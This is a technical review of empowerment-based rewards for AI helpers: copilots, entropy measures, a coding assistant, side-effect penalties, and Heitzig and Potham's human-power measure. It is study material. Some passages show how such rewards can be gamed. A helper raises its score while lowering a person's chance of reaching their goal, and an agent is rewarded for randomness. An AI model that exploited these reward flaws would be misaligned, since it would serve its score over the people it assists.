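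The experiment suits a helper that counts states. The person starts almost unable to move, and only the helper can change that. The goal is somewhere on the grid, so almost anything that lets the person reach more cells also makes the goal easier to reach. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper raised this objection to both of its test environments and asked for harder ones with hazards or obstacles.

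*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later compared Du and colleagues' method with a newer one that the paper proposes. With two blocks on the grid, the older method earned about the same reward and learned faster. In harder versions, with up to ten blocks, it did worse than a helper that moved at random. It also did worse than random actions in all three kitchens of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game for two players. In the cramped kitchen, its average reward was 5.1, compared with 69.3 for random actions. The researchers who ran these tests had a competing method, but that gap is too large to blame on a slightly unlucky setting. Pooling coordinates may be part of the cause, since each extra block adds numbers to the list that describe the block and not the person. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' method on two small grids, where its success depended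 on the horizon.

### Helping people land a spacecraft

Du and colleagues tested the variance proxy with people playing Lunar Lander, a game that most players find very hard. The player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags at a random site. A copilot trained by reinforcement learning shares the controls and can override the player's input when it estimates that another action is sufficiently better.

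Two copilots received a reward for landing at the site but could not see where it was. Both kept a memory of the player's last 20 inputs. One also received a bonus for the variance of the lander's final position over ten random trajectories from its current state. The researchers tried values of $c$ between 0.00001 and 10 and chose 0.001.

The first tests used simulated pilots, made by impairing a trained pilot that landed 58.2% of the time alone. A pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of games alone, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the copilot that had the bonus. A pilot that often repeated its previous action did about equally well with either copilot, landing in 38.4% of games without the bonus and 37.3% with it. The bonus raised success from 5.9% to 9.7% for a pilot that did nothing, and from 2.8% to 10.8% for a pilot that never used the main thruster.

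Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played 25 practice games and 50 games with each copilot. The order varied between players, and nobody told them how the copilots differed. They landed in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it, with standard deviations of 7 and 9 percentage points. A paired t-test gave $p < 0.0001$.

The players' impressions were less clear. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier when it had the bonus (6.4 against 5.55). This was the only one of seven statements with a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The average rating for having enough control over the lander was 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the corrected $p$-value was 0.175. Some players commented that the copilot steadied the lander but reduced their control over left and right. So the study shows that the bonus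 helped people land, but not that it made them feel more in control, which was the point of using empowerment.

Unlike the block-moving helper, this copilot had some information about the player's goal. It earned a reward for landing at the right site, and it could infer something about the site from the player's last 20 inputs. One reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper concluded that the design seemed to combine inferring a goal with ignoring it. Both copilots had the landing reward and the memory of inputs, so comparing them still isolates the effect of the bonus. The comparison shows that, in this game, the variance of random futures was a useful addition to a task reward.

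Another reviewer doubted whether the copilots learned anything from the players. Each copilot had already trained for 500 games with the simulated pilot that repeated its actions, and then had only 50 games with each person. Du and colleagues describe the copilots as learning alongside people in real time, but did not compare them with copilots that stopped learning after the simulated games.

The bonus worked only at a low weight. When Du and colleagues set $c$ too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The bonus rewards variance in where the lander can end up, and landing removes most of that variance because a lander that has touched down stays where it is.

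## Measuring the entropy of future states and next actions

Entropic choice, the second measure that Franzmeyer and colleagues propose, takes account of how likely each state is, which a count ignores. It is the entropy of the recipient's state after $n$ steps under its own policy $\pi$:

$$EC^n(s) = H(S_{t+n} \mid s, \pi) = -\sum_{s'} P(S_{t+n}=s' \mid s,\pi)\,\log_2 P(S_{t+n}=s' \mid s,\pi).$$

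In a small environment, the helper can reuse its transition matrix and take the entropy of the resulting state probabilities instead of counting the states with probability above zero. For the random recipient in cell 3 of the corridor, the entropy after two steps is 1.89 bits with the door shut and 2.20 bits with it open, so opening the door adds 0.31 bits.

The faulty latch raised the count as much as opening the door did, but it raises entropic choice by only 0.0014 bits, so it no longer misleads the helper.

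Entropic choice never exceeds the logarithm of the count. Entropy is the average of $\log(1/p)$ over the possible states, and because the logarithm is a concave function, an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

$$\sum_{s'} p(s') \log \frac{1}{p(s')} \;\le\; \log \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\frac{1}{p(s')} \;=\; \log DC^n(s).$$

Each state with positive probability adds 1 to the second sum, so that sum equals the number of such states. The two sides are equal only when all these states are equally likely. In the corridor, the entropy of 1.89 bits is below $\log_2 4 = 2$, and the entropy of 2.20 bits is below $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$.

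High entropy therefore requires a large count, but entropy can be low even when the count is large. A recipient that goes to one room 99% of the time, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 99 other rooms, has an entropic choice of only 0.15 bits, although the logarithm of the count is 6.64. Entropic choice depends on the recipient's habits as well as its opportunities, which is one reason it can differ from empowerment.

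Entropy also doesn't depend on whether people get the outcome they want. Suppose a person is equally likely to want any of four rooms and presses the button labelled with the one they want. The entropy of their destination is 2 bits if the labels are right, and still 2 bits if the labels are shuffled so that every one is wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the mutual information between a person's goal and their path likewise stays the same when we scramble which outcome follows from which goal, even if the person then never attains the goal they are pursuing.

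### Estimating entropy from samples

Computing the probability of every state is impractical in a large environment, but a helper can estimate entropy by Monte Carlo sampling. The helper collects $N$ random examples of where the recipient was $n$ steps after being in state $s$, calculates the share of examples in each final state, and uses those shares as the probabilities in the entropy formula.

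The estimate tends to be too low because small samples miss rare states. For $K$ reachable states and a large sample of $N$ examples, the shortfall is roughly $(K-1)/(2N \ln 2)$ bits. With five cells and 100 examples, this is about 0.03 bits, much less than the 0.31 bits that the door is worth. With 1,000 equally likely states, 100 examples cannot give an estimate above $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits, although the true entropy is 9.97 bits.

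In a continuous space the sum becomes an integral, $-\int p(x)\log_2 p(x)\,dx$, called differential entropy. It no longer corresponds to a count and can be negative. A position spread evenly over 4 metres has an entropy of 2 bits, and one spread evenly over half a metre has −1 bit. Changing the units of one coordinate adds the same amount to every state's score, so the ranking of states stays the same, whereas it can change under Du and colleagues' variance proxy.

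Exact positions almost never repeat, so a common estimator uses distances between samples instead of the share of samples at each position. It finds the distance from each sampled end state to its nearest neighbour, averages the logarithms of these distances, multiplies by the number of dimensions and adds a constant. The estimate is higher when the samples are further apart. If the recipient cannot move at all, every distance is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. A designer can avoid this by adding a small amount to each distance before taking the logarithm.

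Franzmeyer and colleagues cite work on estimating state entropy as evidence that their measure is feasible in large and continuous environments. But estimating entropic choice requires sampling many possible futures from the same starting state, and a helper that only watches will see one future from each exact state and then probably never see that state again. The helper therefore needs a simulator, a learned model of how the recipient moves, or a way to pool similar starting states.

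### Keeping the helper's own movements out of the score

In a Markov game the state includes the helper's position as well as the recipient's, so using the entropy of the whole state as the score rewards the helper for moving about. Suppose the helper is in its own long passage, where it must stand on a switch to keep the corridor door open. If it stays on the switch, the state has an entropy of 2.20 bits after two steps, all due to the recipient. If it wanders at random far from the switch, its own position adds 2.20 bits to the recipient's 1.89, for a total of 4.09. A helper that maximises this score would keep moving and leave the door shut.

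Franzmeyer and colleagues' solution is to condition on the actions $A^{\text{helper}}$ that the helper takes over the same $n$ steps:

$$EC^n(s) = H(S_{t+n} \mid A^{\text{helper}}, s, \pi).$$

Anyone who knows the wandering helper's two moves also knows where it is, so only the recipient's 1.89 bits remain. Standing on the switch then scores higher, as it should. The chain rule for entropy splits the new measure into two terms:

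$$H(S_{t+n} \mid A^{\text{helper}}) = H(S_{t+n}, A^{\text{helper}}) - H(A^{\text{helper}}).$$

The first term measures the variety of states and helper actions together, and the second, which is subtracted, measures the variety of the helper's actions alone. For the wandering helper, the joint entropy is 5.06 bits. Its two random choices among three moves have an entropy of 3.17 bits, so the difference is again 1.89 bits.

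Leaving the helper's position out of the state would not be enough. Suppose a helper tosses a coin and carries the recipient to one of two rooms. The recipient's position has 1 bit of entropy, although the recipient chose nothing. The entropy is zero when conditioned on the helper's actions.

Conditioning on the helper's actions also has a limit, because it removes only the uncertainty that those actions resolve. If the helper slips on a wet floor, its position can be uncertain even when its attempted moves are known, and the score includes that uncertainty. A designer can deal with both cases by measuring the recipient's own state and conditioning on the helper's actions. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that Du and colleagues' method gave inconsistent results on their grids because its proxy mixed the two agents' options.

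### Immediate choice

Looking many steps ahead takes a lot of computation. Immediate choice avoids this by setting $n = 1$ and assuming that each of the recipient's actions leads with certainty to a different state. The probability of each next state is then the probability of the one action that leads there, so the states and the actions have the same entropy:

$$IC(s) = H(S_{t+1} \mid s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a \mid s).$$

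The helper needs only the recipient's policy in the current state. Conditioning on the helper's action changes nothing, because the two agents act at the same time and the recipient cannot respond to that action when choosing its own.

In cell 3 of the corridor, the random recipient's immediate choice is 1.58 bits whether the door is open or shut, the same as its one-step empowerment.

The assumption that different actions lead to different states fails when the recipient reaches the shut door. In cell 4, moving right and staying put both leave the recipient where it is. The entropy of its next position is only 0.92 bits, but the entropy of its policy is still 1.58 bits, the same as with the door open. A helper that uses policy entropy would therefore see no benefit in opening the door, even when the recipient is right next to it. If the recipient stops trying blocked moves, its policy entropy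 falls to 1 bit, and the helper then has a reason to open the door. Franzmeyer and colleagues say that the assumption often holds when agents move around a space, and that occasional violations did not harm their results.

The recipient in Franzmeyer and colleagues' model favours better actions, so its policy entropy is high when several actions seem about equally good and low when one is clearly best. A recipient that chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an immediate choice of 0.16 bits, whether it is running down its only escape route or walking towards a meal one step away.

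Franzmeyer and colleagues checked the measure in two games by pairing the recipient with either a cooperative partner or one that acted at random. In the foraging game, two agents can collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. With the cooperative partner, the recipient's immediate choice averaged 55.3% of the maximum and its normalised reward was 94.3%. With the random partner, the figures were 19.1% and 4.0%. In a game of tag, where adversaries chase the recipient, immediate choice was 56.7% in the high-reward case and 26.9% in the low-reward case.

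This shows that immediate choice and reward rise together in these games, but with only two kinds of partner per game, it is little evidence about when one would rise without the other. In the foraging game, the two are linked because a recipient waiting beside an apple for a partner who does not come has only one sensible action and gets no reward.

A helper could learn the recipient's policy by watching. It would record each state and the recipient's next action, train a network to predict the action from the state, and calculate the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite existing networks of this kind, but in these two games they calculated the entropy directly from the recipient's policy so that prediction errors would not affect their test of the helper. In tag they took the median over five pretrained networks to make the score less noisy.

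So those experiments do not show that a helper can estimate immediate choice from observation alone. A network trained on few examples of a situation may also give every action a similar probability, even when the recipient has little choice. The helper would then have a reason to steer the recipient into situations that are rare in the training data.

### Opening a fence for a pet

The entropies of states and actions can also go into a single reward, as in the model that Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose for behaviour without external rewards. Their agent tries to make its future path of actions and states as varied as possible. The value of a state is

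$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\bigr)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the entropy of the agent's own next action and $\beta$ is the weight on the entropy of the next state. The state term is already conditioned on the agent's action. An agent whose moves always succeed therefore gains nothing from that term by walking around.

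The entropy of a path is the sum of the conditional entropies at each step, so the agent can collect it step by step like an ordinary reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that empowerment does not add up in this way. They suggest that a negative $\beta$, which would favour predictable results, could approximate empowerment while still adding up across steps.

In one of their simulations, the agent shares an arena with a pet that moves at random. A fence across the arena stops the pet but not the agent, and the agent can open or close it with a lever in one corner. The pet's position is part of the agent's state. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it started. The agent left the fence open for longer as $\beta$ rose, and at $\beta = 1$ the fence was open nearly all the time.

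When state entropy has no weight, the lever is only one more action with which the agent can vary its behaviour. The agent presses it regardless of the pet, so the fence is open about as often as it is shut. If the walls leave the agent four moves in the lever's corner, the lever adds a fifth action and raises the maximum action entropy there from 2 bits to 2.32.

At $\beta = 1$, an agent that looks far enough ahead will usually leave the fence open. In open space the pet has nine moves, including staying put. A straight closed fence beside it blocks three of them, which lowers the entropy of its next position from $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits to $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits. The agent loses about 0.6 bits on every step that the pet spends beside the closed fence, and gains at most 0.32 bits when it uses the lever freely.

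It does not give up the lever completely. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta\, H(S' \mid s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]}{\alpha}\right),$$

so an action becomes exponentially less likely as the entropy that the agent expects to follow from it falls. If closing the fence makes the exponent 3 lower than staying put does, the agent closes the fence about one-twentieth as often as it stays put. Its choice of actions is then less even, and its own action entropy is lower. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, attributes the apparently goal-directed behaviour of these agents to the same trade, in which they accept less entropy now for more later.

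Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call the result a basic form of altruism, but the pet has no goals, so the simulation can show only that the agent gave it more room to move. The state term would also reward the agent for randomness that nobody controls. In another simulation, moves in one room had random results. Agents with a positive $\beta$ could be drawn to that room, although those that gave more weight to the future spent less time there because they needed a reliable supply of food.

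### Deciding when an assistant should stop writing

Next-action entropy is easier to estimate when the recipient is writing text, because a language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used these probabilities to train an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. The assistant should write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. Their method, called Empower, prepares the training examples as follows:

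1. It takes an existing program and cuts it at a random point.
2. A language model estimates the probability of each token that actually follows, given only the text before it.
3. The method adds up the surprise of these tokens, $-\log_2 p$, and keeps the longest continuation whose total stays below a threshold $\eta$.
4. The assistant trains on that continuation, so that it learns to write that much and no more.

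For example, suppose the next four tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30. The first three have a total surprise of 0.12 bits, and the fourth adds 1.74. With $\eta = 0.32$, the value in the simulated tests, the training example ends after the third token. Because the rule uses total surprise, it can also end an example partway through a long run of fairly predictable tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.98, the example ends after ten tokens, even though none of them marks a decision.

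Ellis and colleagues connect the rule to effective empowerment, which they define here as the mutual information between the person's next token $L$ and the future text $L^+$:

$$I(L; L^+ \mid \text{text so far}) = H(L \mid \text{text so far}) - H(L \mid L^+, \text{text so far}) \le H(L \mid \text{text so far}).$$

The upper bound is the person's immediate choice, with tokens as actions. If the entropy of the next token is low, writing it gives the person little influence over the future, and the assistant may as well write it for them. Text satisfies the assumption behind immediate choice better than a corridor does, because adding a different token always produces a different text.

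In practice, Empower replaces the entropy with the surprise of the token that actually appears in the program, which is a very noisy substitute. If the person writes one token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the surprise is either 0.15 or 3.32 bits. The rule also adds up the surprise of many tokens, although the derivation covers only one.

The probabilities come from the untrained version of the assistant, which is not given the problem the program is meant to solve, so entropy may be high for code that is obvious to a programmer who has read the problem. High entropy also does not mean that a decision is important, since a variable's name can be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does.

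Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on solutions to 4,138 competitive programming questions. A language model, either Llama-3.3-70B or Gemma-3-27B, wrote the solutions. The researchers then tested the assistants on 554 other problems, with the same model playing the programmer. The model could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own. The table gives the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

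| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |

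The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average gain of 192% over a supervised fine-tuning baseline, which was trained further on example continuations. The detailed results do not support that average. Gains over assistants trained on the next 20 tokens range from 31% to 191%, with a mean of 107%. That baseline is also weak, because it did worse than the untrained assistant in four of the six comparisons. The abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, no longer includes the 192% figure.

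Empower still had the highest success rate in all six cases. It also led on a score that discounts each success by the amount of text the programmer had to read and write. Its smallest advantage was over an untrained Qwen3-8B whose suggestions stopped at ten tokens. Empower reached 21.8% and the untrained model 19.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

Eighteen people then tried two assistants on one of two Python problems. They worked alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant, and neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. One assistant used Empower with a much looser threshold of $\eta = 4$. The other was an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. A pilot study had favoured these two versions.

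Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more than the other assistant in practice. The reported $p$-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.03. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.24$). Participants accepted only 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's.

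The Empower assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. Participants later deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion. Shorter suggestions alone could explain that difference, even if the assistant was no better at choosing where to stop. Testing the stopping rule itself would have required a comparison with an assistant that made equally short suggestions but stopped at arbitrary points.

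The study also measured what people liked rather than how much influence they had over the program, and the two can conflict. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that a conversation might distort a user's view of reality or lead the user to judge or act against their own values. Users rated the riskier conversations higher.

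## Averaging attainable value over possible goals

When the person chose among four rooms by pressing labelled buttons, the entropy of their destination was 2 bits whether the labels were right or wrong. Expected attainable value differs between these two cases, because it compares where a recipient ends up with where it might have wanted to go. Its formula is

$$EAV(s) = \sum_g p(g)\,V_g(s),$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ and $V_g(s)$ is the value the recipient could attain from state $s$ if $g$ were its goal. If reaching a goal is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, then $V_g(s)$ is the probability of reaching it. With correct labels the person always gets the room they want, so the average is 1. With every label wrong, a person who trusts the labels never does, and the average is 0.

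Suppose each of the corridor's six cells is equally likely to be the goal and the recipient has two steps. From cell 3 with the door shut, it can reach four cells with certainty and cannot reach the other two, so the average attainable value is 4/6. With the door open, the average is 5/6. Opening the door adds 1/6, the probability that the recipient wants cell 5. If cell 5 has the only food and is therefore given a probability of 0.5, and each other cell 0.1, opening the door raises the average from 0.4 to 0.9. The count of reachable cells rises from 4 to 5 wherever the food is.

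Discounting can replace the fixed number of steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the average is 0.60 with the door shut and 0.86 with it open. Cell 6, three steps away, now also adds to the score.

### Computing the average

1. Choose a distribution over goals.
2. Use every goal if there are few of them, or draw a random sample.
3. For each goal, plan or learn a value function. Alternatively, train one network that takes both the state and the goal as input.
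4. Average the values at the state in question.

A helper comparing two states should use the same sampled goals for both. If it draws ten goals for the open door and a separate ten for the shut one, each average has a standard error of 0.12 to 0.15, nearly as large as the difference of 0.17 it is trying to detect. With the same ten goals for both, the shut door can never score higher than the open one, though the two still tie in the 16% of samples that don't include cell 5.

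### Formulas for an agent's own abilities

Researchers first used values for many goals to limit side effects, the damage an agent does because its reward function fails to mention something. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$ alongside the main reward $R$. For each one, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the most reward it could collect on $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then compares the action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

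$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{Scale}(s)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|.$$

The scale term stops the penalty from depending on the size of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The auxiliary rewards need not resemble what the designer wants. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that randomly generated ones still produced cautious and effective behaviour, because a large mistake changes the agent's ability to pursue a wide range of rewards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the method requires the agent to learn an optimal value function for every auxiliary reward, gives the designer no guidance on which $\lambda$ meets a given safety target, and offers no guarantee about how often violations occur.

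The penalty adds up the absolute change in each goal's value instead of averaging the values first. Suppose an action opens the way to cell 5 and blocks the way to cell 1. The average over the six cells stays the same, but two of the six values change by 1 each, so with one auxiliary reward per cell the penalty is 2 before scaling. Taking absolute values also means that gains count the same as losses, so an agent would be penalized for opening the corridor door even if it took nothing away. That suits an agent that should leave things as they are, but an agent that should help ought to be rewarded for gains.

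Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason that side effects matter, which is that somebody may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. If it breaks a vase on the way across a room, it can't later put flowers in it. They add a reward for the ability to do an unknown next task:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\bigr].$$

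Each future task $i$ is to reach one state, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps an optimal policy takes to get there. The distribution $F$ gives every state the same probability. $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, because the method treats $\gamma$ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. Krakovna and colleagues set $\beta$ as high as they could without stopping the agent from doing its current task.

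An older method rewards only the ability to return to the starting state, which is the same formula with a single future task. It stops working when the current task requires something irreversible. In one test, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never move it again, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside to where the agent still can. The agent can't restore the exact starting state after either route, so it loses the reward for reversibility both ways and takes the shortest one. Averaging over many goals gives the longer route a higher reward, because some future tasks involve moving the box.

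The table gives the average number of side effects per episode in four small grids. In the last two, the agent collects coins, which then vanish, so every successful run is irreversible.

| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, one network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

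The network turns the state and the goal into five numbers each, multiplies them pairwise, adds the products, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. It made the calculation feasible on the three-box grid, but the agent still caused about a third of the damage there. Averaging over many goals in larger environments introduces approximation errors of this kind. Krakovna and colleagues also add a baseline to their reward, for reasons that concern other agents.

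Turner and colleagues average over reward functions in order to define power itself, in the paper behind the theorem on optimal policies. The average optimal value of a state has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward for already being in the state, which the agent cannot influence, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Their definition removes both:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[\,V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\bigr].$$

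Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. An agent that can stay in the first state but can visit the second only every other step has a POWER of 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

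With $n$ such states to settle in, the result is $n/(n+1)$, so a second state adds 0.17 and an eleventh adds less than 0.01. In the corridor, each further cell added the same 1/6 because the goals were of a different type. Someone who would be content with any decent café gains little from an eleventh one, while someone looking for one street address gains as much from the eleventh street as from the second.

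### Measuring someone else's abilities

All of these formulas measure what the acting agent itself could do later. A helper that can open the corridor door whenever it likes loses none of its own options by leaving the door shut. Heitzig and Potham criticize attainable utility preservation for this focus on the acting agent. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) also criticizes the future-task reward for it, and uses other agents' values instead.

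To measure a recipient's abilities, the helper has to compute $V_g(s)$ with the recipient's actions instead of its own, and allow for the recipient's skill. Suppose each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the recipient where it is. In two steps from cell 3, the recipient reaches cells 2 and 4 with probability 0.96 each and cells 1 and 5 with probability 0.64 each. Opening the door raises the average from 0.59 to 0.70, a gain of 0.11 instead of 0.17.

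Finally, the value depends on what the recipient expects the helper to do. Suppose the helper plans to open the door just as the recipient arrives. If the recipient expects to find the door shut, it has no reason to walk there, so the plan does not raise its chance of reaching cell 5.

### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham included all three changes in the measure of human power they published in August 2025. Each goal is an event (a set of states), and the robot uses a model of the person to estimate the event's probability.

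The model begins with what the person believes. For person $h$ with goal $g$, the robot calculates how good each action $a_h$ would look:

$$Q_h^m(s,g,a_h) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-h}}\; \min_{a_r \in A_r(s)}\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[\,U_h(s',g) + \gamma_h V_h^m(s',g)\,\bigr].$$

$U_h(s',g)$ is 1 if the next state $s'$ fulfils the goal and 0 otherwise. $V_h^m$ is the value the person expects from then on. The actions $a_{-h}$ are what the person expects other people to do, an expectation that reflects social norms. The minimum runs over $A_r(s)$, the actions that the robot has not ruled out by an earlier commitment, so in this model the person expects the robot to take the worst of them.

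The person then acts partly from habit and partly by weighing these values:

$$\pi_h = \nu_h\,\pi_h^0 + (1-\nu_h)\,\text{softmax}_{\beta_h}(Q_h^m).$$

Here $\pi_h^0$ is the habitual policy and $\nu_h$ is how often the person follows it. The softmax chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta_h Q}$, so a larger $\beta_h$ means fewer mistakes.

Next, the robot works out $V_h^e(s,g)$, the probability that the goal is fulfilled if the person behaves in this way and the robot follows its real policy. The person's power in bits is

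$$W_h(s) = \log_2 X_h(s), \qquad X_h(s) = \sum_{g} V_h^e(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

A person who can choose among $k$ goals and attain any of them for certain has $X_h = k$.

Heitzig and Potham model the person as pessimistic about the robot to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not to be realistic. In one of their examples, a person wants either task A or task B and faces two buttons. If the robot commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, a person with $\beta_h = 3$ presses the right button 95% of the time, and with $\zeta = 2$ the score is $X_h = 2 \times 0.95^2 \approx 1.8$. If the robot plans the same responses without telling the person, both buttons look equally bad in the worst case, so the modelled person picks at random and the score is $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$. If the robot ignores the person and does A, one goal is certain to be achieved and the score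 is 1.

So the robot labels the buttons, as it should. But if the person presses the right button less than 71% of the time, doing A regardless scores higher than offering the labelled buttons, since $2 \times 0.71^2 \approx 1$. A person who makes many mistakes, or who the robot believes does, therefore gets no choice.

The model can also have more than one solution in environments where agents can return to earlier states, because the person's expected value depends on their future behaviour, which in turn depends on the expected value. Someone who expects to choose badly later expects to gain less from the better action now, and so takes it less often. Heitzig and Potham found a two-state example with three consistent solutions, in which the person takes the better action 52%, 59% or 72% of the time.

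### What the exponent does

Raising each probability to the power $\zeta$ rewards reliability. Compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses, which together cover four outcomes. At $\zeta = 2$,

$$X = 2 \times 1^2 = 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad X = 4 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^2 = 1,$$

or 1 bit and 0 bits. With an exponent of 1, both would score 2.

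Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive this form from axioms. If moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, the function applied to each probability must be convex. If discounting every goal equally never changes which state ranks higher, the function must be a power function, and convexity then gives $\zeta > 1$. The logarithm follows if power adds up across two games that don't affect each other. They favour $\zeta = 2$, partly because power then ranges symmetrically around zero, from $-\log_2 k$ when each of $k$ outcomes occurs with probability $1/k$ whatever the person does, to $\log_2 k$ when the person can choose any of them.

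The convexity disadvantages people whose goals are hard to attain. Suppose a person can attain either of two goals with probability 0.5, and the helper changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The plain average stays at 0.5, but $X$ rises from 0.5 to 0.82. If the person wanted the second goal, the helper has earned a higher reward while reducing their chance of attaining it from 0.5 to 0.1.

The exponent also limits how many options a robot offers. If a person chooses among $k$ actions, each fulfilling a different goal, they make more mistakes as $k$ grows, and the score is highest when $k$ is about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$. For $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$ this is 19 options, and the person picks the wrong one 47% of the time. With three options they would pick the right one 91% of the time, but the score would be less than half as high. Most people would find a menu overwhelming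 if they chose wrongly from it about half the time.

### Adding up over people and time

When several people are present, the 2025 version combines their scores into the robot's reward:

$$U_r(s) = -\Bigl(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}\Bigr)^{\eta}.$$

At $\xi = 1$ each person adds $1/X_h$ to the sum, so the people with the fewest options affect the reward most. If two people have ten options each, taking one from the first lowers the reward unless the second gains at least two.

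Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ to protect a person's last binary choice. If two people have two options each, their terms sum to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Reducing one person to a single option raises that person's term alone to 1, so no gain for the other can make up for it. This protection no longer holds with three people. If they have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If one then drops to a single option while the other two rise to five, the sum falls to $1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4$, and the robot gains.

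The 2026 paper states that, in general, no gain to $k$ other people who start with one bit each can offset the loss of one person's last bit if $k \le 2^{\xi}-1$. Protecting one person against a million others therefore needs $\xi$ of about 20, and at that value the score depends almost entirely on the least powerful people. That priority may be right, but it is much stronger than in the setting the paper tested.

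The exponent $\eta > 1$ has a similar effect across time, because it penalises one very bad moment more than two moderately bad ones with the same total. The robot sums discounted future rewards and picks better actions with higher probability, but it doesn't always pick the best one. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to full maximisation because the formula might leave out some important aspect of power, which a full maximiser could drive to an extreme.

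### The gridworld experiment

Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in a small grid with one robot and one person. A locked door separated the person from their goal, only the robot could open it, and the key was elsewhere. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. It first learned how the person would behave under each goal if the robot acted in the worst possible way for that goal, and then learned its own policy from the resulting power scores. The settings were $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = 1$ and $\eta = 1.1$, with discount factors of 0.99.

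In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the person's way. A robot rewarded for opening doors would have no reason to move out of the way.

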